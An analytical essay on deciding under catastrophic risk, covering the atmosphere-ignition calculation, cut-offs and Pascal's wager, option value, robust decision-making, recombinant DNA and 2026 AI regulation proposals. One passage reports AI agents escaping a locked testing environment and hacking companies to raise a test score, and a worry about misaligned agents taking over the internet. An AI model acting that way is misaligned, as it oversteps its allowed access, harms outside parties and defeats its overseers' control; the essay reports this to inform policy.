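The best-known case of this kind comes from the Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked whether a nuclear explosion could set off fusion in the nitrogen in the air and burn away the atmosphere. The documented calculation is in *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs*, a 1946 Los Alamos report by Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller. They found that the heated air would lose energy through radiation faster than fusion could supply it, so the reaction was unlikely to sustain itself. They gave no probability of disaster, and they recommended more work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis.

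The story that the scientists had agreed on a threshold dates from 1959, when the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders. In her account, they would have stopped if the chance of destroying the world had been above about three in a million, and their calculations put it slightly lower. The physicist Hans Bethe, who had worked on the problem in 1942, denied that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was impossible. The figure still circulates, and Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, mentions it as a chance that Compton was right to take into account.

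Even Bethe's verdict of "impossible" holds only if the calculation was sound. A good model can fail, as one did in 1954 when Los Alamos's Castle Bravo test released 15 megatons of energy instead of the predicted 4 to 8. Ord and colleagues recount that the designers understood the physics but had left out the contribution of one form of lithium.

### Pascal's wager and cut-offs

If a large enough loss can outweigh any small probability, anyone can influence a decision by describing a sufficiently terrible outcome. Critics compare this to Pascal's wager. One reply, as with the catastrophe principle, is that both acting and not acting have some remote chance of leading to catastrophe. Ord and colleagues write that dropping a pencil might destroy the world, but so might not dropping it, and nobody has a reason to think either more likely. Rendall adds that if a catastrophe were infinitely bad,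 cutting emissions and continuing them would both have an infinite expected loss, since cuts might conceivably cause a depression and then a nuclear war. If the loss is enormous but finite, the probabilities matter again, and high emissions are much more likely than cuts to cause the disaster.

But opposite possibilities may not cancel exactly. Rendall adapts an example from Elster in which television broadcasts might attract aliens, who might save the world or destroy it. If one outcome seems even slightly more likely than the other, that difference could outweigh everything else about television. Rendall would reserve extreme caution for threats with a well-supported causal mechanism, such as climate change. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) argues that the comparison with Pascal doesn't apply to AI, because people claim probabilities of disaster that are far from tiny.

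Another reply is to ignore any probability below some cut-off, but it is hard to say where to set it. In the fat-tailed version of the regulator's problem, Allow ranks first with a cut-off of 0.1 percent, but Restrict does with a cut-off of 0.05 percent. The result also depends on how the regulator describes the outcomes. With the 0.1 percent cut-off, a loss of exactly 8000 is too improbable to count, but "a loss of 4000 or more" counts because its probability is 0.25 percent.

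Phillips-Robins gives a more general argument against cut-offs. A 99.999 percent chance of saving a million lives is better than certainly saving one. Saving many more lives, with that chance multiplied by 0.99999 again, seems better still. After about 1.4 million such steps the chance of success is only one in a million, though each step looked worthwhile. Anyone who rejects the final gamble must either say which step was a mistake or deny that a series of improvements always makes things better overall.

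Bounded utility avoids this by limiting how good or bad any outcome can be. Human extinction could serve as the limit on losses, but people disagree about how bad it would be. The choice of limit can change the decision. With losses capped at 2000, Allow scores 78 and beats Restrict, but with a cap of 4000 it scores 73 and loses. A cap of 2000 also means that the regulator treats a loss of 8000 as no worse than a loss of 2000.

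Phillips-Robins suggests that many extravagant claims deserve so little belief that the problem doesn't arise. If a claim becomes a hundred times less credible each time its promised benefit grows tenfold, its expected value falls as the promise grows. This reasoning works against a stranger who names an arbitrary number, but it helps less when a power law fits the available data well, because the large losses are then part of an evidence-based forecast.

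### What an agency can do with fragile numbers

In 2022, Phillips-Robins proposed changing how US agencies analyze risks that could kill tens of millions of people or end humanity. The main proposal would amend Circular A-4, the White House's guidance on weighing the costs and benefits of new federal rules. Agencies would still have to estimate probabilities and losses, including those in the tails. When the result relied on a very low probability of a very large loss, they would also have to give a plausible case for the policy in words. Under a companion set of principles, agencies should not dismiss a risk just because its probability falls below an arbitrary threshold. An executive order would require agencies with relevant risks to report on them every year.

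In the fat-tailed example, the regulator could publish Allow's score for each cut-off, showing that Restrict comes out ahead only if losses of 8000 are included. It would then have to explain what could cause a loss that large and why the safeguards would still hold the loss to 60. Outsiders could challenge these explanations more easily than a probability of 0.0625 percent. The proposal doesn't specify what an agency should do if the numbers and the written case support different policies, so an official would still have to decide.

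## Waiting for evidence and choosing robust policies

Officials can sometimes postpone a decision until better evidence arrives. Waiting usually has drawbacks, but it may prevent an irreversible mistake.

### The value of keeping a choice open

Consider a simpler problem than the one in the regulator's table. A technology pays 100 if it is safe and −1000 if it is dangerous. There are no safeguards, approval is irreversible, and a ban pays 0. The regulator can decide now or wait a year, at a cost of 10, for a study that will reveal which kind of technology it is. If *p* is the probability of danger, the expected utilities are:

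- Allow now: 100(1 − *p*) − 1000*p* = 100 − 1100*p*
- Wait: 100(1 − *p*) − 10 = 90 − 100*p*

Waiting removes the possible loss of 1000 because the regulator will ban the technology if the study finds it dangerous. Waiting is better than allowing the technology now whenever *p* is above 1 percent.

| Probability of danger | Allow now | Ban now | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | **94.5** | 0 | 89.5 |
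| 5% | 45 | 0 | **85** |
| 20% | −120 | 0 | **70** |
| 95% | −945 | **0** | −5 |

Between 1 and about 9 percent, a regulator who could only allow or ban would approve a technology that needed studying first.

Option value is what people gain by keeping a choice open until they know more. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher introduced the idea in 1974, using the example of a natural area that people could develop or preserve. If they preserve it, they can still develop it later, but they can't undo development. *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (Henry, 1974) examines a planned ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. It proves that planners who replace uncertain quantities with their averages will choose the irreversible option too often, even if they don't mind risk. The case for waiting therefore follows from expected utility once the calculation includes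 the chance to learn, and doesn't require maximin or risk aversion.

Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, separate this gain from the overall advantage of waiting. At a 5 percent probability of danger, a regulator who waited a year and learned nothing would then allow the technology, for an expected utility of 45 − 10 = 35. With the study, the expected utility of waiting is 85, so the information is worth 50. That value is never negative, but it can be smaller than the loss from the delay. At a probability of 0.5 percent, the information is worth only 5 and the delay lowers expected utility by 10, so the regulator should allow the technology now even though the decision is irreversible, which is consistent with Arrow and Fisher, who never claimed that irreversible actions are always wrong.

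Their result holds most clearly for all-or-nothing decisions. When people can choose how much to develop now and how much later, the prospect of learning doesn't always favor a smaller start.

### When waiting does not help

According to the OECD, the argument for waiting requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. If no evidence arrives, the regulator faces the same choice a year later and is 10 worse off. Poor evidence also weakens the argument. If the study never raises a false alarm but detects only half of all dangerous technologies, waiting is better than allowing the technology now only if *p* is above 2 percent. If it detects fewer than about 11 percent of them, waiting is not the best choice at any value of *p*. A case for delay, including for current proposals to slow AI development, is therefore incomplete without an account of what people will learn in the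 meantime.

Sometimes people can learn only by using the technology. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where companies may have to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. They think this is unusual in environmental disputes and note that biologists, for example, can study the medicinal value of a forest's plants without anyone cutting the forest down. If information comes only from development, the case for some development becomes stronger, to a degree that depends on how much development it takes to learn something.

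In the example, releasing the technology to 1 percent of its users might reveal any danger at a loss of 10 instead of 1000. If delaying full approval causes a loss of 10, and we ignore the trial's own small benefit, the trial is worth 100(1 − *p*) − 10*p* − 10, or 90 − 110*p*. This is nearly as good as a study without any release. But a small trial limits the loss this way only if the harm is proportional to the number of users. A trial of an organism that can spread by itself might cause the whole loss.

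The people who learn about a technology's harms may also keep their findings to themselves. *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024) points out that scientists and private laboratories are often best placed to discover these harms, but often disagree with regulators about how far to develop the technology. When they disagree, they have little incentive to report their beliefs truthfully.

Delay can also do irreversible harm, because patients may die while a cure for a fatal disease is being studied. Suppose a year's delay to such a cure loses 60 if the technology is safe and nothing if it is dangerous. Waiting is then worth 40(1 − *p*), and it beats allowing the technology now only when *p* is above about 5.7 percent.

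In *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006), Sunstein based a version of the precautionary principle on option value. Under his irreversible-harm principle, regulators who know little about the likelihood or size of an irreversible harm should be willing to pay for the option of preventing it later. The principle has a limit, because an option can cost more than it is worth. Sunstein also recognized that precautions can be irreversible. The OECD's example of irreversible spending is a fishing fleet, which owners can't easily convert to another use. Similarly, if a government makes an industry build specialized containment plants and the technology turns out to be harmless, the industry can't recover the money. Option value can therefore favor delaying a regulation that requires such spending.

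### Adopting a technology gradually

A government can approve a risky technology in stages instead of fully approving or halting it. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy in which each sector can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may have a hidden flaw that will eventually cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some sectors that have switched will be unable to switch back. Each year without a disaster makes the flaw less likely, so the best plan is to start with the sectors where a disaster would do the least damage and add others as confidence grows.

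Their numerical example assumes a 20 percent probability that the flaw exists. If it does, the disaster happens after 20 years on average. After 20 years without a disaster, the probability of the flaw falls to about 8 percent, and after 40 years to about 3 percent. If disaster struck, half of the sectors using the technology would be unable to stop using it, and the yearly damage would be between one and five times what they produce. If the old technology improves by 2 percent a year, full adoption of the new one should take about 40 years if the new one improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 if it improves by 3.8 percent.

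In the model, a more capable technology should spread more slowly because it also does more damage when it goes wrong, and because fast growth makes the distant future so valuable that a few years' delay matters little by comparison. In sectors where the damage would be smaller than the benefits, a more capable technology should spread faster.

The exact dates deserve little weight. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the new technology starts out no better than the old one, so some of the delay occurs because adopting it at first brings no benefit. They also assume that people learn about the flaw at the same rate however few sectors use the technology. They argue that people can recognize many kinds of misuse before a technology is widespread, but accept that early adoption might speed up learning or increase the risk.

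Companies that bear only part of the damage will adopt the technology too early. Taxes tailored to each sector would correct this, but the government would need to know how much damage to expect in each. A simpler policy is to let the less dangerous sectors adopt freely and make the others wait until a set date.

Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, allow for learning both from the passage of time and from use. They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on the scale a company may reach by each date, which the regulator adjusts as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it ran the technology itself with only its own information. In their model, the company knows at least as much as the regulator and wants to expand more than society would want it to. If such a company stays below the cap, it has probably seen a reason for caution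 that the regulator would share.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that this policy gives the best guaranteed result across everything the company might know and a wide range of things it might want. Of the policies with that guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would never have a reason to abandon partway. The guarantee is a form of maximin, but it covers only the company's knowledge and motives. The regulator still needs a probability that the technology is dangerous to set the cap.

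### Recombinant DNA

Biologists tried a pause followed by graded restrictions in the 1970s, soon after they learned to combine DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in rodents, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues objected, and Berg put the experiment off. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking researchers everywhere to postpone the experiments that seemed most dangerous, such as putting genes from tumor viruses or new kinds of antibiotic resistance into bacteria.

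In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference center in California. They recommended resuming most recombinant DNA research under precautions that matched its estimated risk, and continuing to postpone a few experiments. The precautions included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of the American research, issued similar strict guidelines.

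The evidence that followed was mostly reassuring. Specialists who met at Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1977 concluded that the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli* was very unlikely to cause an epidemic. NIH researchers also tested one of the original fears by exposing mice to bacteria carrying the DNA of polyoma, a mouse virus. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. The NIH began relaxing its guidelines in 1979, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little or no special containment.

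Several features of the case made this learning possible. The fears were specific enough to test, since researchers could check in sealed laboratories whether the bacteria survived in the gut or passed on a virus. Graded precautions let other work continue, which produced more evidence. The initial pause lasted only seven months, relatively few laboratories had the necessary skills, and most American ones depended on public money, so getting them to comply was fairly easy. A technology that many rival companies are developing, and whose worst effects might appear only after wide use, would lack most of these advantages.

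The case shows that officials can loosen rules when the evidence allows it, so temporary restrictions do not always become permanent. It is weaker evidence that such a process would catch a serious danger in time, because the danger in this case turned out to be small. James Watson, who had signed the 1974 letter, later regretted the moratorium.

### Robust decision-making

When useful evidence is years away, the regulator can look for a policy that will do reasonably well however the uncertainty resolves. Robust decision-making is a method that researchers at RAND developed for this purpose. Lempert (2025), in *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, describes its aim as better decisions instead of better predictions. It has five steps:

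1. List the policies, the uncertainties, the models that connect policies to results, and the measures for judging those results.
2. Simulate each policy in many futures, each of which is a different combination of assumptions.
3. Search the results for the conditions under which each policy fails to meet its goals.
4. Compare the policies' strengths and weaknesses, revise them to deal with the failures, and run the simulations again.
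5. Choose signposts, which are developments to monitor, and triggers, which are the readings at which the policy will change.

The regulator's table can serve as a very small model. Suppose the probability of catastrophe is 0.1, 1, 5 or 20 percent, and a catastrophe under Restrict means a loss of 60 or, if the pessimistic engineers are right, 900. These combine to give eight futures. Suppose also that the troublesome state keeps its 10 percent probability and that a policy is acceptable if its expected utility is at least 25. Allow is then acceptable in six futures and Restrict in seven. Ban is never acceptable, because it always yields 0.

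Restrict fails only when catastrophe is 20 percent likely and the safeguards don't work. The regulator could therefore begin with Restrict, test the safeguards and monitor accidents, and switch to Ban if the safeguards fail the tests and accidents become frequent. In the future where Restrict fails, switching early would avoid most of an expected loss of 119. Testing and monitoring help only if they give a warning before the catastrophe.

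### Planning for the Colorado River

The Colorado River supplies water to nearly 40 million people and irrigates more than 4.5 million acres of farmland. In 2010 seven American states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation, which manages the river's water, began studying whether the river could meet their needs for the next 50 years. They couldn't agree on a single forecast because a warming climate had made past flows a poor guide.

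The study, completed in 2012, combined 1,959 possible sequences of river flow with six scenarios for demand and two for operating the reservoirs, making 23,508 futures. The flow sequences came from historical records, evidence of ancient climates, and climate models. A computer model then simulated the river month by month to 2060, including 12 reservoirs, each with its own operating rules.

Two of the main goals were to send an average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet of water a year to the lower states and to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, above 1,000 feet. An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre one foot deep. Existing management missed both goals in many futures. The lower states were vulnerable if the river's long-term flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. Such conditions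 had already occurred in the historical record, so planners could not easily dismiss them.

The participants then designed four packages of measures such as conservation, wastewater reuse and desalination. One package gave priority to a reliable supply and another to the environment. The third contained every measure from both, and the fourth contained only the measures common to both. In the simulations, managers checked the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell and the flow over the previous five years. When the readings fell below set values, they carried out the next measure on the list, so they built expensive projects only in the futures where they were needed.

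The trigger settings affected the outcome. In follow-up work in 2015, Bloom compared two versions of the same strategy in one simulated future. The version that acted on an earlier warning kept Lake Mead above 1,000 feet.

A water agency in Southern California has used the method more narrowly. *Developing Key Indicators for Adaptive Water Planning* describes how researchers tested the agency's 25-year plan in many thousands of cases and derived early-warning indicators from the results. According to RAND's *Metropolitan Water District of Southern California Case Study*, the analysis only set up a way to monitor the existing investments and didn't compare alternative strategies.

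Analysts in both cases had a detailed model of a physical system. Participants on the Colorado who disagreed about the future climate could still agree on how water moves between reservoirs. Nobody has a comparable model of how an AI policy affects the chance of a catastrophe, so an AI regulator would have to rely on judgment for much of the second step.

### What counts as acceptable

In the eight futures above, the lowest expected utility is −126 for Allow, −119 for Restrict and 0 for Ban, so maximin selects Ban. Robust decision-making also counts the futures in which a policy does well, and its users try to improve a policy that does badly before rejecting it. They sometimes measure regret, as in minimax regret, but they often ask only whether a policy is acceptable, which depends on the standard they set.

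| Lowest acceptable expected utility | Allow | Restrict | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 of 8 | 7 of 8 | **8 of 8** |
| 25 | 6 of 8 | **7 of 8** | 0 of 8 |
| 70 | **4 of 8** | **4 of 8** | 0 of 8 |
| 80 | **4 of 8** | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 |

A cautious analyst could favor Ban by setting the standard at 0, and an ambitious one could favor Allow by setting it at 80, without naming a probability. Counting successes also ignores how badly a policy fails, so missing the standard by 1 point counts the same as missing it by 1,000.

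The ranking also depends on which futures the analyst lists. With the standard at 70, Allow and Restrict tie. Adding a 2 percent probability of catastrophe to the list, under both views of the safeguards, puts Allow ahead by 6 to 5. Adding a 4 percent probability instead puts Restrict ahead by 5 to 4. The ranking changes even though the analyst has learned nothing new. Assigning equal probabilities has the same weakness, since splitting a state could change the decision.

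In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Mogensen and the philosopher David Thorstad examined this approach, which they call robust satisficing. It means looking for an option that is good enough across a wide range of futures instead of the best option in the most likely one. They worry that the rule may seem appealing because its users rely on probabilities they say they don't have. Success in seven futures out of eight sounds reassuring mainly because people assume that the seven are together more likely than the eighth. They also ask why anyone should settle for good enough, since an analyst who cares about robustness could still choose the policy that scores highest on some measure of it.

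Mogensen and Thorstad also look for a justification in voting theory. Their approach treats each future as a voter who approves of every policy that does acceptably there, and selects the policy with the most approvals. This avoids weighing a large gain in one future against a small loss in another. But somebody still has to decide which futures to include, and a future in which everyone dies counts no more than one in which a policy narrowly misses its target.

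These objections count against treating the tally as a final verdict. They matter less if analysts use the simulations to find weaknesses and improve policies, as they did for the Colorado River. A committee can also publish its standard and its list of futures, so that outsiders can repeat the analysis with their own standards and futures.

### Preparing for AI crises

Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness*, propose using these methods to prepare governments for AI emergencies. They start from a failure of ordinary risk ranking. An influenza pandemic headed the British government's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the preparations didn't allow for people without symptoms spreading a disease, as happened with COVID-19. They would therefore ask what a government must be able to do in many different crises, without first ranking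 the crises by likelihood.

They consider four threats: concentration of power, loss of control over AI, biological attacks using AI, and cyberattacks using AI. For each threat they pick three yes-or-no features, such as whether somebody intends the harm, and look for a scenario to fit each of the eight combinations. They do this to avoid a lopsided list like the one in an American planning exercise, where 12 of 15 national scenarios involved terrorism, which skewed the resulting list of capabilities.

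Next, raters ask whether each government capability applies in each scenario, whether officials could use it in time, and whether anything could replace it. They then score its effectiveness and side effects. A government can apply different decision rules to the same ratings, such as looking for capabilities that help in many scenarios without backfiring, or for those that are indispensable in the worst ones.

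The pilot covered only 13 of 65 capabilities, and the research team supplied the ratings itself. Mobilizing institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under most rules. But under a rule that counted only decisive measures, mobilizing institutions qualified in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing AI systems already in use qualified in 32 percent.

Mengesha and colleagues suggest that if the rankings stay similar under most rules, a government could act before settling how cautious to be. Their evidence is preliminary, and the rules agree partly because they use the same effectiveness ratings. Giving every scenario the same weight also brings back the problem of which futures to count. When several scenarios fitted the same combination, the team chose the more severe one, which is reasonable for emergency planning but favors measures against extreme events.

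*The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would state in advance how they would respond to a set of crisis scenarios, and what would trigger each response. The registry could then reveal plans that conflict or leave gaps. Companies might also post bonds that they would lose if they failed to act when a trigger was met.

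Setting the triggers would be difficult. Mengesha notes that false alarms undermine trust and create pressure to relax the standards, while missed warnings let harm build up. Signposts also need regular measurement by skilled staff, or they turn into occasional check-ins that give no early warning. Even a timely warning is useful only if officials can respond. In the great majority of pilot cases, raters judged that a government couldn't use the capability in time unless it had prepared beforehand.

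## Decisions about advanced AI

Suppose an AI developer asks the regulator for permission to train a model much stronger than any that exists. The regulator can let the developer start now, let it start under conditions such as outside testing, or tell it to wait. These options resemble Allow, Restrict and Ban in the regulator's table, but waiting gives up less than a permanent ban because the regulator can still grant permission later. The regulator's choice may also change the probability of a catastrophe, which is fixed in the table.

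### Whether the probabilities are missing

The regulator needs to know the chance that training one particular model leads to disaster, and recent models provide some evidence about that. Published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost zero to almost certain, which seems to meet Rawls's condition about unreliable probabilities, but those estimates mostly cover decades of development.

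In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worries that within 6 to 12 months an equally misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. This danger is specific enough that tests of the next model could partly check for it.

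Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give a reason for caution about such tests. A model's average error in training falls predictably as developers add data and computing power, but particular abilities can appear suddenly. GPT-3, released in 2020, could learn a new task from a few examples, although it was built much like earlier, smaller models. A regulator who understands the current model well might therefore still misjudge the next one.

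Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, objects to treating AI as a roll of dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how developers build the technology and how societies govern it. The regulator may then only need to know how much the conditions would lower the risk. Suppose they reduce the payoff of a safe model from 100 to 80 and leave the loss in a catastrophe at 1000. They are then worth imposing if they lower the chance of catastrophe by at least about 1.8 percentage points when it starts at 5 percent, or about 1.7 points when it starts at 10 percent. A regulator unsure whether the initial chance is 5 or 10 percent could still decide if it could estimate the reduction.

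### What waiting gives up

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases in the next 5 to 10 years and greatly speed up economic growth. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Sunstein also accepts that eliminating AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The condition requires that people care little about the gains they give up, and they clearly care about these, so a permanent ban fails it.

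The economist Charles Jones found in *The AI Dilemma* (2024) that the risk of extinction worth accepting for faster growth depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra income falls as people get richer. As a simplified example, suppose AI will either kill everyone or permanently multiply income by ten. Death has a utility of 0, today's income is 1, and a year of life at that income has a utility of 6. The table shows the highest risk worth taking under three assumptions about the utility of an income of *c*.

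| If income doubles, an extra dollar is worth | Utility | Risk worth taking for ten times the income | For unlimited income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much | 6 + ln *c* | 28% | Approaches 100% |
| A quarter as much | 7 − 1/*c* | 13% | 14% |
| An eighth as much | 6.5 − 1/(2*c*²) | 7.6% | 7.7% |

In the middle row, ten times the income has a utility of 6.9. The gamble is worth taking if 6.9 times the chance of survival exceeds 6, which requires a risk below 13 percent. Utility in that row can never exceed 7, so even unlimited wealth would raise the acceptable risk only to about 14 percent.

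If AI also doubled the years people had left, the acceptable risk would be much higher, above 50 percent in all three rows. Jones likewise found that medical advances raise the acceptable risk considerably, because cures and extinction both change people's chance of staying alive.

These figures compare building AI now with never building it, so they don't show that anyone should hurry. The philosopher Nick Bostrom examined timing in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), mainly from the standpoint of people already alive. He compares superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since without it everyone now living will eventually die. Under many of the assumptions he tried, the best plan was to develop the technology quickly and then pause briefly before fully deploying it.

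A rough calculation shows how much a one-year delay must reduce the risk of extinction to be worthwhile. About 60 million people die each year, or 0.7 percent of the world's population. Suppose, very optimistically, that a safe superintelligence would prevent every death from the day it arrived. Waiting a year would then be worthwhile for people now alive if it lowered the chance that AI kills everyone by roughly 0.7 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, a reduction of about 0.07 points would be enough. The required reduction would be smaller still if the calculation included future generations, who would never exist after an extinction.

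The first year of waiting might achieve that, but the tenth might not. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about controlling dangerous models from the weak ones available then. He now believes that an extra year or two of safety research could greatly reduce the risk. The condition about gains can therefore nearly hold for a short delay with a definite research plan, but it fails for a permanent ban.

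### Worst cases on both sides

Training a much stronger model could lead to an outcome that people could hardly accept, but so could waiting. Amodei rejects a halt partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. A less careful company might also train the model that the regulator had blocked and cause the same catastrophe.

Maximin gives a developer little guidance if human extinction is possible whether it trains now, trains under conditions or waits, because all three options then have the same worst outcome and rank equally. A developer that waits while others carry on also hasn't secured the minimum that Rawls's argument relies on, although its choice may still change the probability of disaster.

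### One firm, one state or everyone

Anthropic made an argument of this kind in 2026, when it removed a pledge to stop developing its models if it couldn't control their risks. According to Prothom Alo's *Doomsday tech*, the company argued that if it paused alone, less cautious rivals would dominate the industry and make it less safe.

Whether a careful AI firm would lower the risk of catastrophe by pausing depends on what its rivals would do. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 10 percent if the careful firm stays in the lead, 15 percent if it pauses and a careless rival overtakes it, and 5 percent if every firm pauses. With these invented numbers, pausing lowers the risk only if the other firms are more likely than not to pause too.

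Any firm can make the same argument about its competitors. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, complained that the company believes it must build the technology itself because nobody else will act responsibly. If several companies each think they are the careful one, most of them are probably wrong. Axios describes their position as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does better by continuing, whatever the others do, although all would prefer that everyone slow down.

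Individual firms have nevertheless managed short pauses. OpenAI stopped training its latest models for two weeks in August. Anthropic has postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Rivals also copy some precautions. After Anthropic promised to give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, OpenAI made the same promise, although Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, reports that neither company has fully provided that access.

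How long anyone can safely wait depends on their lead. In Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei estimates that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. One company can therefore wait only weeks or a few months before a rival overtakes it. The American government could make all its companies wait together for perhaps half a year. It can't make developers in China wait, which is one reason Amodei wants to keep restricting exports of advanced chips.

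If all the countries able to build such models agreed to wait, waiting would remove the worst case instead of leaving somebody else to cause it. Maximin would favor such an agreement if inspectors were certain to catch anyone who cheated. They can't be certain, so a state has to estimate how likely the others are to comply. With the invented numbers above, joining lowers the risk if that chance is better than even, and good inspections would make compliance more likely.

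Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether an indefinite pause would be desirable if it bound every relevant party. If Amodei would oppose it even then, his case against a pause depends on the benefits of AI and his belief that companies can build it safely, not on China or careless rivals. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of that belief in Amodei's essay.

### Acting before the evidence is complete

Tokson calls AI a prime example of a technology that warrants maximin. On this view, regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, even when nobody can calculate its costs and benefits. Governments already act on risks they can only estimate, such as pandemics and climate change. Tokson also overstates expert agreement by citing a majority of AI experts who put the chance of extinction or something equivalent at 10 percent or more. Only one version of the 2023 survey question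 produced such a majority.

Tokson's position is milder than maximin because it allows that regulation might be wrong if the benefits it blocks probably outweigh the harms. Tokson supported California's SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of the most advanced models. The bill was closer to Restrict than to Ban, the option maximin selects. The governor vetoed it in September 2024.

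Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law already obliges governments to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even though scientists don't agree on its probability. They derive this duty from the right to life in human rights law and the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate what the principle requires. If they are right, governments could meet the duty either by setting conditions for developers or by making them wait. The right to life could also support an argument against waiting, because a delayed cure could come too late for some patients.

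Kolt and colleagues argue for acting early because, by the time regulators understand what an AI system can do, it may be too late to control it. Similarly, lockdowns and border closures work best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. Sunstein's support for strong protective measures applies to cases like this, where waiting to learn would be imprudent. Kolt and colleagues also want rules that regulators can revise quickly, since some early measures will turn out to be mistakes.

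Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan put more weight on what happens outside the AI companies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), they argue that changes in people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, will determine how fast it affects the world. They recommend reforming institutions and call society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. Suppose better preparation cut the loss under Allow in the regulator's table from 1000 to 500. With the troublesome state at 10 percent, the probability at which Restrict becomes better than Allow would rise from about 1.8 to 3.7 percent. Such preparation would help against cyberattacks or epidemics, but recovery plans would not help in a catastrophe that killed everyone.

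### Current proposals as decision rules

A rule for AI has to specify what triggers action and who must prove what. The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive, because whoever bears it then loses. Here is how the main American proposals stood on December 5, 2026.

| Proposal | Trigger | Who must show what | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None yet | Nobody | Open letter, July 2026 |
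| Anthropic's threshold | Observed or expected speed-up in AI progress | The company assesses itself | Company policy; met in November |
| Amodei's plan | Training or internal use of a new model | Developers assess risks; outsiders test | Proposal, November 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act | "Imminent catastrophic risk", for a suspension | The government identifies the risk | Introduced in July, since revised; not law |
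| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | The developer must obtain approval | Introduced December 3; not law |
| SAFE AI Act | Internal use or release | The model must meet government standards | Discussion draft |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A serious incident | The company reports; the government may order a shutdown | In a House committee |

The letter's signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". By early August, 1,324 employees of AI companies had signed, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026). Mowshowitz explains in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* that the signatories want to prepare the means of slowing down and are not asking anyone to slow down now. The tools are meant to make a later slowdown possible without committing anyone to it, so people with very different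 estimates of the risk can support the request.

Anthropic's threshold concerns AI that speeds up AI research. In an amended securities filing on November 10, the company said it had met the threshold because of its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than its observations of current models. A trigger based on expectations gives earlier warning but more false alarms. But Anthropic wrote the policy, judged whether the threshold was met, and had already dropped its pledge to halt, so outsiders can't rely on the threshold to stop a training run.

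Two AI bills would reverse the burden of proof. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act as a full licensing system that would require approval before any advanced model went on sale. By contrast, the original FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

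Each rule leads to a different kind of mistake. Suppose the model, like the technology in the example about waiting, is worth 100 if it is safe and −1000 if it isn't. With a 20 percent chance of catastrophe, it does more harm than good on average, but it might be allowed because officials can't show that disaster is imminent. With a 1 percent chance, it is worth 89 on average, but it might be blocked because the developer can't prove that it is safe enough. Licensing is the better rule if wrongly allowing a model is more common or does much more harm than wrongly blocking one, which is likely when a catastrophe can't be undone.

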